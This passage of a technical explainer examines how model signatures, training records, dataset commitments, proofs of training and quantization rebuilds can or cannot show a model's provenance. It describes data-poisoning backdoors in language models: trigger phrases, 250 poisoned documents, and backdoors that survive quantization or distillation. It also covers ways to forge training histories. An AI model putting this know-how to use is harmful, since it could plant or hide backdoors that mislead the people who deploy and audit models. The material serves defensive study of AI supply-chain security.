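| Deletes the signature and alters the weights | Finds no signature | Fails, because the weights don't match the signed list |
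| Keeps serving a withdrawn version | Passes | Fails once the hospital has the new list or the old one expires |

TUF lets the hospital detect that something is wrong, but it can't force a registry to deliver Heron 1.1. How long detection takes depends on the expiry dates. If the timestamp lasts a day, a registry can hide a new version undetected for up to a day. With a shorter period, an outage at the signing service blocks honest users sooner.

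Such a delay can occur in NVIDIA's AICR, which uses TUF to find out which log to sign to. If its stored copy of the TUF data is out of date, AICR can fall back from Rekor v2 to v1 with only a warning in its own logs. The problem lasts at most until the timestamp expires and AICR fetches a new copy.

The delay can be much longer if the registry holds some of the TUF keys. Suppose Northfield signs the list of its models, while the registry signs the snapshot and timestamp. When Northfield adds Heron 1.1, the registry can keep issuing fresh timestamps for the old list. The hospital won't notice until the old list expires, which could be a year later if Northfield signs it only once a year. TUF recommends keeping the keys for such lists offline, which makes frequent signing inconvenient. If Northfield ran the timestamp service itself, the hospital would notice the freeze within a day, but Northfield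 would have to keep a server running.

Deleting the signature is probably the easiest of the four for a registry, because the signature is a separate file beside the model. Deleting it also removes the obstacle to altering the weights. So few models on Hugging Face have signatures that a missing one would raise little suspicion. TUF prevents this only if the hospital already has Northfield's root file and refuses to download Heron any other way. A simpler rule, that any model from Northfield must have Northfield's signature, would work just as well against this attack, as long as the program rejects unsigned models instead of just printing a warning.

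As with signatures, the protection depends on the checking program. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a 2022 flaw in go-tuf, a TUF client. The program compared the version numbers of new files with zero instead of with the version numbers it had stored, so the rollback check always passed. Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw.

### Withdrawing a correctly signed model

Suppose Northfield discovers a backdoor in Heron 1.0 a month after release. The signature is valid, and nobody stole a key or tampered with a file.

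Sigstore's ten-minute certificates don't help here, because they only limit how long a stolen signing key is useful. Sigstore designed model signatures to be verifiable "at any time", including after the certificate has expired, so any model, including a bad one, stays verifiable for years. Northfield can't delete the log entry either, because the log is append-only.

Cancelling a long-lived certificate would be too broad a response, as it is after a key theft, because it would also cast doubt on Northfield's good models.

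Northfield instead has to publish a new statement that withdraws the file with the hash b52…, and the hospital has to look for it. If the statement is a notice on the registry, a dishonest registry can leave it out, and the hospital can't tell whether a notice was left out or never existed. An expiring list of approved models avoids this. Northfield removes Heron 1.0 from the list, and a hospital that can't get a recent list stops accepting the model.

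That strictness has a drawback for models, which people may keep using long after the producer stops supporting them. If Northfield went out of business, its last list would expire and the hospital would have to reject every version of Heron, including the good ones. Northfield could avoid this by setting long expiry dates, but then a withdrawal would take longer to reach everyone.

Researchers may also want a withdrawn model, for instance to study the backdoor. TUF allows extra information about each file in the signed list, so Northfield could keep Heron 1.0 there with the label "withdrawn, research only". The hospital's software would have to read the label and act on it.

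Requesting a model by its commit identifier protects against reused account names but makes withdrawal harder. The identifier always leads to the same files, so a hospital that uses it will keep loading Heron 1.0 unless it separately checks for a withdrawal. The same applies to a host that downloaded the model before the withdrawal. Quayside would need to check the current list each time it loads the weights, and periodically on servers that run for months.

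Even then, Northfield's list wouldn't cover the file Quayside runs. Smallweights' quantized copy has its own hash, c08…, so a program that looks for b52… won't find it. Smallweights would have to withdraw the copy, or Quayside would need a reliable record that c08… came from Heron 1.0.

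## Does a signed training record show what a model was trained on?

If Heron 1.0 turns out to have a backdoor, its training record is the obvious place to look for the cause. But a signed record is easy to misread, because it seems to support three claims at once:

1. Nobody has changed this record since Northfield signed it.
2. This record lists these data.
3. Heron came from exactly these data.

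A signature establishes only the first claim. A data commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of a dataset, establishes the second. Neither establishes the third, the one the hospital cares about.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer. The proposal is one person's draft for the IETF, which publishes internet standards, and is not itself a standard. In the sample training record, the producer fills in one field stating that all the documents are licensed and another stating that a screening for poisoned documents flagged none. To verify the whole chain, a verifier checks every signature and confirms that each record contains the hash of the one before it, but does not compare the data with the weights.

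The sample record also lists 15 million documents and 1.2 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), an average of 80,000 tokens per document, or about the length of a novel. The numbers are presumably placeholders, but a real record with an equally odd average would still pass signature verification.

### Committing to a dataset

The root of a Merkle tree, the hash structure that public logs use, already works as a commitment. Northfield can publish the root and later prove that a document is in the tree. But with training data, Northfield may also need to prove that a document is absent, for instance to a newspaper that suspects it of copying an article, and it wants to keep the rest of the dataset secret.

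Meiklejohn and colleagues solve both problems by hiding the entries and scattering them over random-looking positions:

1. Northfield computes a position for each document with a verifiable random function. The function needs a secret key, and its output looks random to everyone else, but Northfield can prove that an output is correct. Each document has only one provable position.
2. At that position, Northfield stores a hash of the document together with a random number. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a document, hash it and look for a match.
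3. Northfield builds a Merkle tree over the occupied positions and publishes the root.

When the newspaper asks about an article, Northfield proves the article's position and then shows whether the dataset has a document there. Suppose positions have three bits and the dataset has three documents, at 010, 110 and 111. The root then has two branches, labelled 010 and 11, and the second splits into 110 and 111. If the article's position is 100, Northfield reveals the two labels at the root. It can't invent different labels, because the root hash covers them. 100 starts with neither 010 nor 11, so the dataset has no document at that position. Real positions are far longer, so two documents practically never share one.

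(The paper's pseudocode for the verifier appears to have the "present" and "absent" cases the wrong way round. Anyone who implements the scheme should follow the text.)

Creating the commitment and its proofs takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured this with existing code from Parakeet, a registry designed for WhatsApp. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds to produce or check. They ran out of memory beyond that size but expect that storing the tree on disk would allow billions of entries. At the same rate, a billion would take about 16 minutes.

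A proof of absence covers only the exact entry that somebody asks about. If Northfield removed the advertisements from the newspaper's article before adding it, the stored version has a different hash, and Northfield can truthfully prove that the original file is absent. An entry may also be a whole dataset, and then a question about one article has no useful answer. The newspaper would need to know how Northfield cleaned and divided its data to conclude much from the proof.

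The scheme works best for small additions to a model's training data. Someone who fine-tunes an image model (trains it further) on a few hundred pictures could list them all and prove that none came from a particular artist. Others would have to account for the base model's data.

### Poisoned documents outside the commitment

Suppose Northfield commits to a clean set of 100 million documents, then trains Heron on that set plus 250 poisoned ones. The hospital runs every check available to it:

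| Check | Result | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signature on the training record valid? | Yes | Northfield signed the record |
| Are Textbank's documents in the committed set? | Yes, the proof verifies | Northfield trained on them |
| Is a known poisoned document absent from the set? | Yes, the proof verifies | Northfield trained on it anyway |
| Does the record contain the hash of Heron's weights? | Yes, b52… matches | Those weights have a backdoor |

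The proof of absence is the most misleading of these. It correctly shows that the poisoned document is missing from the committed set, but the hospital wanted to know whether the document was used in the training run, which the proof does not cover.

An employee with write access to the cluster could also add the documents after Northfield computed the commitment, and Northfield would then sign the record in good faith. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the proofs become meaningful only once somebody can be sure that the trainer computed the commitment correctly.

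The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

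Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after seeing the trigger and write normally otherwise. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

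The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this barely affected the result. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when it saw the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, but the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish attack. Sharif's draft overstates the result in claiming that about 250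 documents can compromise a model of any size, since the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. An auditor trying to detect them by comparing the declared amount of data with the amount of computing would need to measure both to within about two parts in a million.

### Records that go out of date

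A record can also list everything Northfield used and still describe the wrong content. Some datasets contain web addresses instead of the pages or pictures themselves, and whoever trains a model downloads the content later.

Suppose Textbank's dataset is a list of web addresses. Textbank inspects the pages in January and signs the list, whose hash is 7a1…. In March the owner of one website lets its domain lapse, and an attacker buys it and replaces the pages. Northfield downloads them in April. The list hasn't changed, so its hash still matches, and both companies have signed accurate records. But Heron's training data include text that Textbank never inspected.

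*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2024) argues that poisoning attacks are feasible, and Souly and colleagues rely on this conclusion when they assume that an attacker can alter pretraining data.

Textbank could sign a hash of each page's content along with its address, so that Northfield could reject any page that had changed. But pages also change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, so this check would reject a lot of good data. Northfield can instead commit to the bytes it downloaded, which establishes what data it had but not whether anyone inspected it. It should also keep the copies, because an auditor who visits the addresses two years later may find different content.

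### Proof-of-learning

The direct way to test whether Heron came from the listed data is to repeat the training and compare the weights. This takes as much compute as the original run, and the weights still wouldn't match exactly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that small variations in the hardware's arithmetic produce slightly different weights even when the same training is repeated faithfully.

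*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a cheaper test. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and notes which data it used between them. The verifier picks a segment, say from checkpoint W1 to checkpoint W2, retrains it from W1 and gets its own version, V2. It then computes

error = distance(V2, W2) / average of distance(V2, W1) and distance(W2, W1)

and accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance. If the weights moved by 10 units during the segment and the verifier's version ends 0.5 units from the reported one, the error is about 5%.

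The original purpose was to settle who owns a model, on the theory that a thief has the final weights but not the history that led to them. Researchers soon found ways to invent a history:

- **Choosing the starting point:** Training should begin from random weights. An attacker can choose weights that look random but lie close to the finished model, so that a short and genuine training run connects the two.
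- **Altering the data:** An attacker can add slight noise to the training examples so that each update moves the weights towards the finished model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes the freedom to modify the dataset as essential to its attacks.
- **Reordering the data:** The order of genuine examples also affects where the weights go, so an attacker can steer them without altering a single example.
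- **Including a false step:** *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) studies histories with at least one update that honest training could not have produced but that still pass verification.

Proof-of-learning is also too weak for a training record, because it aims to stop only forgeries that take less computation than honest training. A thief may have no reason to do more computation than that, but Northfield might, if it had data to hide. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore defines a stricter task, in which the trainer has to report the original history and not just a plausible one. A trainer could cheat by reporting a single long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the previous one ended. Northfield could then show the auditor the last, clean part and leave out the part with the poison.

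### Training transcripts

Choi and colleagues tried to close these gaps. In their scheme, the trainer gives the verifier a transcript consisting of the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

Their first defence takes away the trainer's choice of starting weights and data order. Both come from a random seed that depends on the dataset:

s = H(H(d1) || H(d2) || … || H(dn) || r)

Here d1 to dn are the documents, and r is a short number that the trainer can vary to run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order. The trainer therefore can't design a document to push the weights in a particular direction, because the weights when the document is used depend on a seed that can't be computed until the document is final.

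The second defence uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorization(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the loss is 3.2 on unseen documents and 3.0 on d, the memorization is 0.2. It jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then fades. A verifier can test a sample of documents against the checkpoints and see whether the jumps appear where the transcript puts them. Testing 1% of the documents cost about 1.3% as much as the training run. The verifier then retrains only the segments that look suspicious.

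Choi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and checked the memorization effect on published models of up to 1 billion parameters. Their tests detected a transcript that joined two separate runs, because the model from the second run showed no memorization of the first run's data. They also detected checkpoints computed by averaging instead of training, and runs that skipped even a small part of the declared data.

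Undeclared additions are much harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for memorization of documents it doesn't know about. It can instead look for segments where the weights moved unusually far. This worked when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more of a different kind. In their run, 5% of a segment is about 25 million tokens, roughly 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents, which would all fit in one of the run's 18,000 batches.

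Retraining a segment probably wouldn't reveal a few extra documents either, because their effect would be hard to tell from ordinary hardware variation. The paper concedes that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so the trainer can't fix the data in advance. The verifier also sees the data, weights and code, which Northfield may accept only if the verifier is a regulator.

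### Replaying updates during the run

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the retraining into the run itself. A recording program sits beside the training job and does the following for each update:

1. It records hashes of the batch of data and of the model's state before the update.
2. It records a hash of the state after the update.
3. It draws a random number to decide whether to check this update. In the experiments the chance was 1%.
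4. If it checks the update, it repeats the calculation from the saved state with the declared data. A different result makes the certificate invalid.

The updates to be checked are drawn after the records are made, so the trainer can't cheat only on the updates that will go unchecked. Hashing every weight at every update would take too long, so the program hashes a much smaller projection of the weights. An attacker who changed the weights between updates without changing the projection would have to alter a great many of them, which makes the change easier to find.

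An exact replay is far more sensitive than retraining a long segment and allowing a tolerance. Any undeclared document in a checked update should change the result. The chance of catching an attack that affects k updates is about

1 − 0.99^k

If Northfield spread the 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates, checking 1% of updates would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one poisoned update. Checking slightly under 2% would raise the chance to 99%. But if Northfield packed the documents into 25 updates, the chance from checking 1% would fall to 22%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any meaningful amount of poisoning, but they distributed their attacks evenly over the run.

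An attacker who packed the documents together would need more of them. Souly and colleagues found that it takes more poisoned examples to teach a model the behaviour when each batch contains many of them, possibly because the model learns it over a number of separate updates. Nobody has yet measured which of the two effects is larger.

Liu and Sharma also record a hash of every passage of a fixed length in the training data. A newspaper could therefore search for a few sentences of an article, which avoids much of the problem with exact copies. If Northfield declared the poisoned documents to the recording program, every replay would succeed, but anyone who knew what to look for could find the documents' hashes in the certificate.

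The system handled models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a run split over two GPUs, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. In the same comparison, Choi and colleagues' method could not reliably detect added data, and storing full checkpoints for replay was far slower.

The recording program is the weak point because it runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or extract its secrets. This is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the machine and can study the program for as long as it likes. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the assumption, but Liu and Sharma chose the scrambled program because it is faster. Such a recorder could also run on isolated hardware.

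### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For training, the statement is that a particular algorithm, run on the committed data, produced the committed weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the algorithm can't stay secret, because the verifier needs it to check the proof.

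The trainer first turns the whole calculation into equations. For a single weight, one of them is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient is the direction of change that the batch of data calls for. Other equations show how the gradient follows from the committed documents. If Northfield had slipped in an extra document, the gradient would be different and the equations would not hold.

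Checking all the equations one by one would take as much work as training, so the proof compresses them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one of the main techniques, sumcheck, which suits neural networks because they consist largely of long sums. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer has to answer consistently. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false total almost certainly leads to a contradiction.

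This approach could establish the third claim outright. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) states that swapping in an unapproved example, skipping an update or changing a setting would make its proof fail, except with negligible probability. Among earlier systems, *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, ZkAudit proves that the committed weights came from the committed data and then lets auditors ask further questions about either.

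The obstacle is the trainer's cost. The following figures come from Xia and colleagues and from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*:

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 600 s, plus 3,690 s to commit |
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image model | 3.5 million | 328 s |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image model | 10.1 million | 882 s, plus 218 s to commit |
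| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step of a language model | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s to commit |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished language model's score on a test | 13 billion | 131 s, excluding commitment |

The times come from different machines and settings, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, a run of 18,000 steps, like the GPT-2 run above, would take Kaizen about six months on a network a twelfth the size of GPT-2.

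VeriLoRA works on much larger models because it covers only low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the base model unchanged. Proving a training step still takes about a thousand times as long as running it. For a 1,000-step fine-tuning run, the proofs would take between one and a half and three days, which some producers might accept. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model also uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one GPU only because the program works through the layers one at a time.

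Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no proof system had scaled to large models at a reasonable cost. That still seems right for training from scratch. Liu and Sharma mention a 2026 proposal by Peigné and colleagues for proofs at the scale of the most advanced models, but describe it as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

The last system in the table avoids the work of proving the training run by proving only how well the trained model predicts test texts, though its full title includes the phrase "proof of training". Northfield would commit to Heron's weights before an auditor chose the texts, so it couldn't tune the model to them. Northfield would then prove how well the committed weights predict those texts. Liang and colleagues estimated their times by adding up benchmarks of the separate operations on synthetic inputs, so a complete proof could take longer.

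Such a proof can support a suspicion that Northfield used a certain text, since an unusually low loss on that text suggests the model memorized it. It wouldn't reveal the 250 poisoned documents, because a model with a backdoor scores normally unless the auditor's test happens to include the trigger. The paper warns against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

Even if proving the entire run were practical, Northfield could still hide the poison. One way would be to include the 250 documents in the committed set from the start. The proof would still be valid, and keeping the data secret would also hide the poison. The hospital could ask for proof that a particular document was absent, but it would have to know which document to ask about.

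Northfield could also start from weights that already had the backdoor and correctly prove that it trained them on clean data from then on. If a model is trained from scratch, deriving the starting weights from a seed, as Choi and colleagues do, can prevent this. That doesn't work for fine-tuning, which has to start from weights that somebody has already trained. The proof identifies the base model by its hash but doesn't cover the data used to train it. Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the language-switching backdoor weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text.

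## Does a signature still hold after a model is quantized or fine-tuned?

Northfield's signature doesn't cover altered copies of Heron. Quantization rewrites almost all the weights, so the copy has a different hash. Quayside runs Smallweights' file, c08…, so if the hospital checks that file against Northfield's manifest, the check fails. It fails the same way whether Smallweights quantized Heron honestly, added a backdoor or started from a different model.

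A new signature from Smallweights, which CoSAI recommends, would show who made c08… but not that it is a faithful copy of Heron.

Sharif's draft standard tries to close this gap with a signed quantization record containing the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization program. But Smallweights supplies all three hashes, so it could list b52… with a file unrelated to Heron. The record also includes how far the weights in each layer moved, so a verifier can reject a copy with unusually large errors. This check would expose crude tampering but could miss a small, well-chosen change. In the March 2026 version, the procedure for verifying the full chain has no step for the quantization record.

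### Rebuilding a quantized file

The more reliable test is to quantize Heron again and compare hashes. Software developers call this practice reproducible builds, and according to Liu and Tsai, more than 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system pass such a test. To rebuild c08…, somebody would need four inputs:

1. **The weights:** the full-precision model that Smallweights started from.
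2. **The recipe:** the precision of each part of the model. A label such as Q4_K_M means roughly four bits for most weights, but a quantizer may keep some parts at higher precision.
3. **The calibration data:** statistics on which weights matter most, which the quantizer collects by running the model on sample text. GGUF users call the resulting file an importance matrix.
4. **The environment:** the version of the quantization program, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor.

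In their August 2026 survey of popular GGUF repositories, Liu and Tsai found that none of the 198 with a model file recorded the build environment, so none had a complete record for rebuilding its file bit for bit. They also checked whether a stranger could obtain the other inputs. For each repository, they read the metadata at the start of one model file and searched the model card.

Of the 198 repositories, 148 lacked only the record of the program version and build environment. The other 50 also lacked the original weights or the calibration data. The count of 148 is generous, because full-precision weights anywhere in the declared base model's repository were enough to qualify. It would fall to 111 if each repository had to supply its own full-precision file.

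Publishers are only partly to blame, since the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. On their model cards, 19 named the version of llama.cpp, the program most people use to make GGUF files, but none named the compiler or the processor type.

### Why a compiler changes the weights

The compiler can change the output file, even when the program and inputs are the same, because it affects how numbers are rounded.

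A quantizer divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale. It then stores each weight as a small whole number, called a code, so that

weight ≈ scale × code

Some formats also add an offset. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest overall error in the block. A weight of 0.36 gets the code 4 if the scale is 0.10, but 3 if the scale is 0.11.

During the search, the program repeatedly calculates a × b + c. Some processors can do this in one step and round only the final result, while others round the product first. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds it to 5.61 first, the answer is 0.01, and if it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. The method the program uses depends on the compiler. When two scales are almost equally good, this small difference can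 change which one the program picks, and the block then gets different codes.

Liu and Tsai confirmed an earlier report of this effect. They quantized one model on computers with ARM and x86 processors, the two most common types, using the compilers' default settings. The files from the two machines differed in three of the four formats they tried. After they switched off the combined step, the files matched in all four formats.

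The differences are harmless in themselves. They affected 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, and switching off the combined step had no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text. But a single differing bit makes a hash comparison fail, so a verifier who finds a mismatch can't tell whether it came from a harmless difference or from tampering. The developers of llama.cpp could prevent most of these mismatches by switching off the combined step by default. A proposal to do so was still open in September 2026.

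### The rebuilding trial

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. The files were two quantized versions of each of four of Alibaba's Qwen models. The table shows how many they reproduced exactly.

| Information used | On x86 | On ARM |
|---|---|---|
| The model card and the files it names | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the recipe | 7 | 2 |
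| The same, plus the recipe, with the combined step switched off | 7 | 5 |

The model cards included neither the recipe nor the compiler setting. On x86 the compiler setting made no difference to these seven files, because the default build already rounded the product first. A GGUF file lists the precision of each of its parts, so a verifier can copy the recipe from the file and try a few likely compiler settings. This works for some recent files, but Liu and Tsai didn't measure how often it would work across all 198.

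The eighth file didn't match under any of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried. The publisher had made it with an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. On ARM, two more files failed to match, each because of a single part in which blocks containing only zeros had different codes for the same values.

The calibration data was harder to reproduce than the weights. For one model, Liu and Tsai used the same sample text and program version as the publisher to recalculate all 186 sets of statistics in the importance matrix, and none matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the recalculated matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. Smallweights would therefore have to publish its importance matrix and include its hash in the signed statement.

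Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a manifest of all the inputs. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the quantization and publish signed results in a transparency log, whether or not their output matched. The hospital would only need to look up c08… in the log, as long as at least one honest rebuilder had tried to reproduce the file. A tool called ggufpacker already publishes such results for files it packs itself. Where nobody can rebuild a file exactly, which may be the case for formats that need a GPU, a hardware attestation of the conversion could substitute.

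### What rebuilding cannot catch

A matching rebuild shows that Smallweights followed its stated recipe with its stated inputs. The inputs themselves may still be bad.

The most serious case is a model deliberately built to behave normally at full precision and misbehave only once it is quantized. Researchers have made such models. Smallweights could quantize one honestly, every rebuilder would get the same hash, and the copy would still be dangerous. Tests of the full-precision model wouldn't reveal the problem, so the hospital should want test results for the quantized copy that Quayside runs. It is unclear how easily these attacks transfer to other models. In a preliminary attempt, Liu and Tsai ran the published code for one of them on a small model and got no working backdoor.

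The starting weights may not be Northfield's either. GGUF quantizers usually convert the original model into a full-precision GGUF file first and then quantize that file. Rebuilders who start from the converted file don't check the conversion. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for one repository and got an exact match, so tracing a copy back to the original developer's weights is possible.

A dishonest quantizer could also choose calibration data that makes the copy worse in a particular way. The signed manifest would show which data the quantizer used, and the rebuild would match, but somebody would still have to judge whether the data were suitable. The same applies to the chat template, the text that a program wraps around each user's message, because the quantizer can supply its own.

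A verifier who can't rebuild a model exactly can't rely on the size of the differences in its weights to tell harmless changes from tampering. Liu and Tsai found that a typical rounding difference moved a weight by 0.014 standard deviations, while a typical random edit moved it by about 0.27. Their statistical test detected random edits once they affected between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights, depending on how many build environments the verifier had to allow for. At the upper end, about two million edits could go unnoticed in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test also missed a targeted edit that changed the model's answer to a chosen question. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding, not the test, as a defence.

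### Checking a random sample

Rebuilding a whole file takes time, so a verifier may be tempted to rebuild only a random sample of it. Suppose the file has N units, a dishonest quantizer altered m of them, and the verifier checks k units at random. Each check misses the altered units with probability 1 − m/N, so the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If 1,000 units in a million are altered, each check has a 99.9% chance of missing them. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of detecting the tampering.

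That is a good result for checking 0.3% of the file, but it depends on there being many altered units. With 100 altered units, the verifier needs about 30,000 checks for the same 95%. With one altered unit, it has to check 950,000 of the million. (The formula allows for checking the same unit twice, which hardly matters for small samples. For a single altered unit it is better to rule out repeats, and then the chance of success is simply k/N.)

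Liu and Tsai consider a 7-billion-parameter model whose file has about 27 million units of 256 weights each. If 100 units were altered, a verifier would need to check about 810,000 units to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The hashes proving that each checked unit belongs to the file would total about 0.65 GB. The verifier would probably also have to download all 14 GB of the original weights, because an ordinary hash of the original covers only the whole file. It might as well then rebuild everything instead of sampling. Sampling is least useful against the small, targeted edits that the statistical test also misses.

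### Fine-tuned models, adapters and merges

Rebuilding is rarely an option for a fine-tuned model, because a repeated training run is expensive and doesn't match exactly. Verifiers therefore have to rely more heavily on a signed statement of parentage. What it should contain depends on how somebody made the new model:

| Type of model | How it is made | What the signed statement needs |
|---|---|---|
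| Fine-tuned model | Further training changes the parent's weights | Hashes of the parent, the training data, the code and the result, plus the settings |
| Adapter | Training produces a small add-on and leaves the parent unchanged | The same, with the hash of the add-on as the result |
| Merge | A program combines the weights of several models | The hash of every parent, each parent's share, the method, the program version and the hash of the result |

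The statement should identify parent models by hash, because "Heron" could mean version 0.9 or 1.0, or a stranger's model under a reused account name. Sharif's draft is of little help here because its record for a model's weights has a field that points to the training data but none for a parent model.

Naming an adapter's exact parent matters even if nobody is dishonest. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that loading an adapter onto a different version of its parent gives undefined behaviour. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) took a random sample of 80 public adapters, 40 for each of two model families, and checked whether each would work with the version the researchers had chosen. Only six passed. Of the adapters that loaded at all, 66% had been trained for a different parent, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they did almost nothing. The mismatched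 adapters may work well with their own parents, but the result shows how often a user would go wrong by choosing an adapter based on the family name alone.

Merges are easier to check than fine-tuned models because merging is ordinary arithmetic on the parents' weights, which someone rebuilding the model could repeat. Some merging methods discard part of the weights at random, so for those the statement would also need to include the random seed.

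Most publishers don't state a model's parent, let alone sign the statement. Hugging Face has an optional field for it, but nobody verifies the entries. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a measurement that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parent. In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), both producers and users of models ranked undocumented parents and information scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and academic papers as the two biggest obstacles to tracing a model's history.

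The latest producer's statement covers only the latest step, so if a company fine-tunes Smallweights' copy of Heron, the company's signature doesn't cover what Smallweights did. CoSAI suggests that whoever alters a model should verify the parent's signed claims, then include the verified information in the new attestation. Otherwise the hospital has to check each generation itself. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that most were at most two generations from an original model, but the longest line of descent had 40 generations.

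Producers would also have to agree on what counts as a parent. Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution* counts a model as a parent if another was made from it by fine-tuning, adding adapters, merging, quantization or distillation (training one model to imitate another). Sharing only a design, a tokenizer or training data doesn't count. Under these rules, a model that learned from text written by Heron isn't necessarily Heron's descendant. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) suggest recording such influences anyway, in a list of a model's components that includes its teacher models and the models that generated its synthetic training data.

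### When a parent is withdrawn

If Northfield withdraws Heron 1.0 because of a backdoor, the signatures on all of its descendants remain valid. This could affect many people. Of the 109,211 models in the 2025 study, 98,436 (about 90%) descended from 161 base models.

A backdoored model's descendants may still have the backdoor, since further training doesn't reliably remove it. Chang and colleagues also cite experiments in which a specially built backdoor passed from a teacher model to its student through distillation. Not every flaw survives every alteration, so somebody has to test each descendant or stop using it until it has been tested.

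Somebody has to find them first. Northfield could use signed parentage statements to search for every model that lists b52… as a parent, then for every model that lists one of those, and so on. But *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) points out that a record of descent can't show whether it is complete. If Smallweights never recorded where c08… came from, the search won't find c08… or anything made from it.

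The paper concludes that such a search can help explain who is affected but shouldn't decide which models are safe to use. Quayside could apply this by accepting only models that have a complete signed ancestry with no withdrawn members, instead of rejecting models on a list of Heron's descendants. This would exclude c08…, but it would also exclude most models on Hugging Face today and wouldn't catch a producer who signs a false ancestry.

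Sharif's draft has no procedure for withdrawing a model. Its revocation notices cover only stolen keys for signing a model's answers.

If the parent is removed from the registry, a fine-tuned model keeps working because it has its own full set of weights, but an adapter stops working for anyone who doesn't already have a copy of the parent. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), earlier studies of the AI supply chain didn't examine what happens when a model disappears. The paper covers applications that depend on models run by commercial hosts. After a host retired a model, some applications failed without a visible error because their software caught the error message and passed it on as if the model had written it.

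### Weight fingerprints

Without a signed record of a model's ancestry, a verifier can compare the models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning and quantization usually change the weights only slightly. A weight fingerprint is a set of measurements of the weights that stay roughly the same after such changes.

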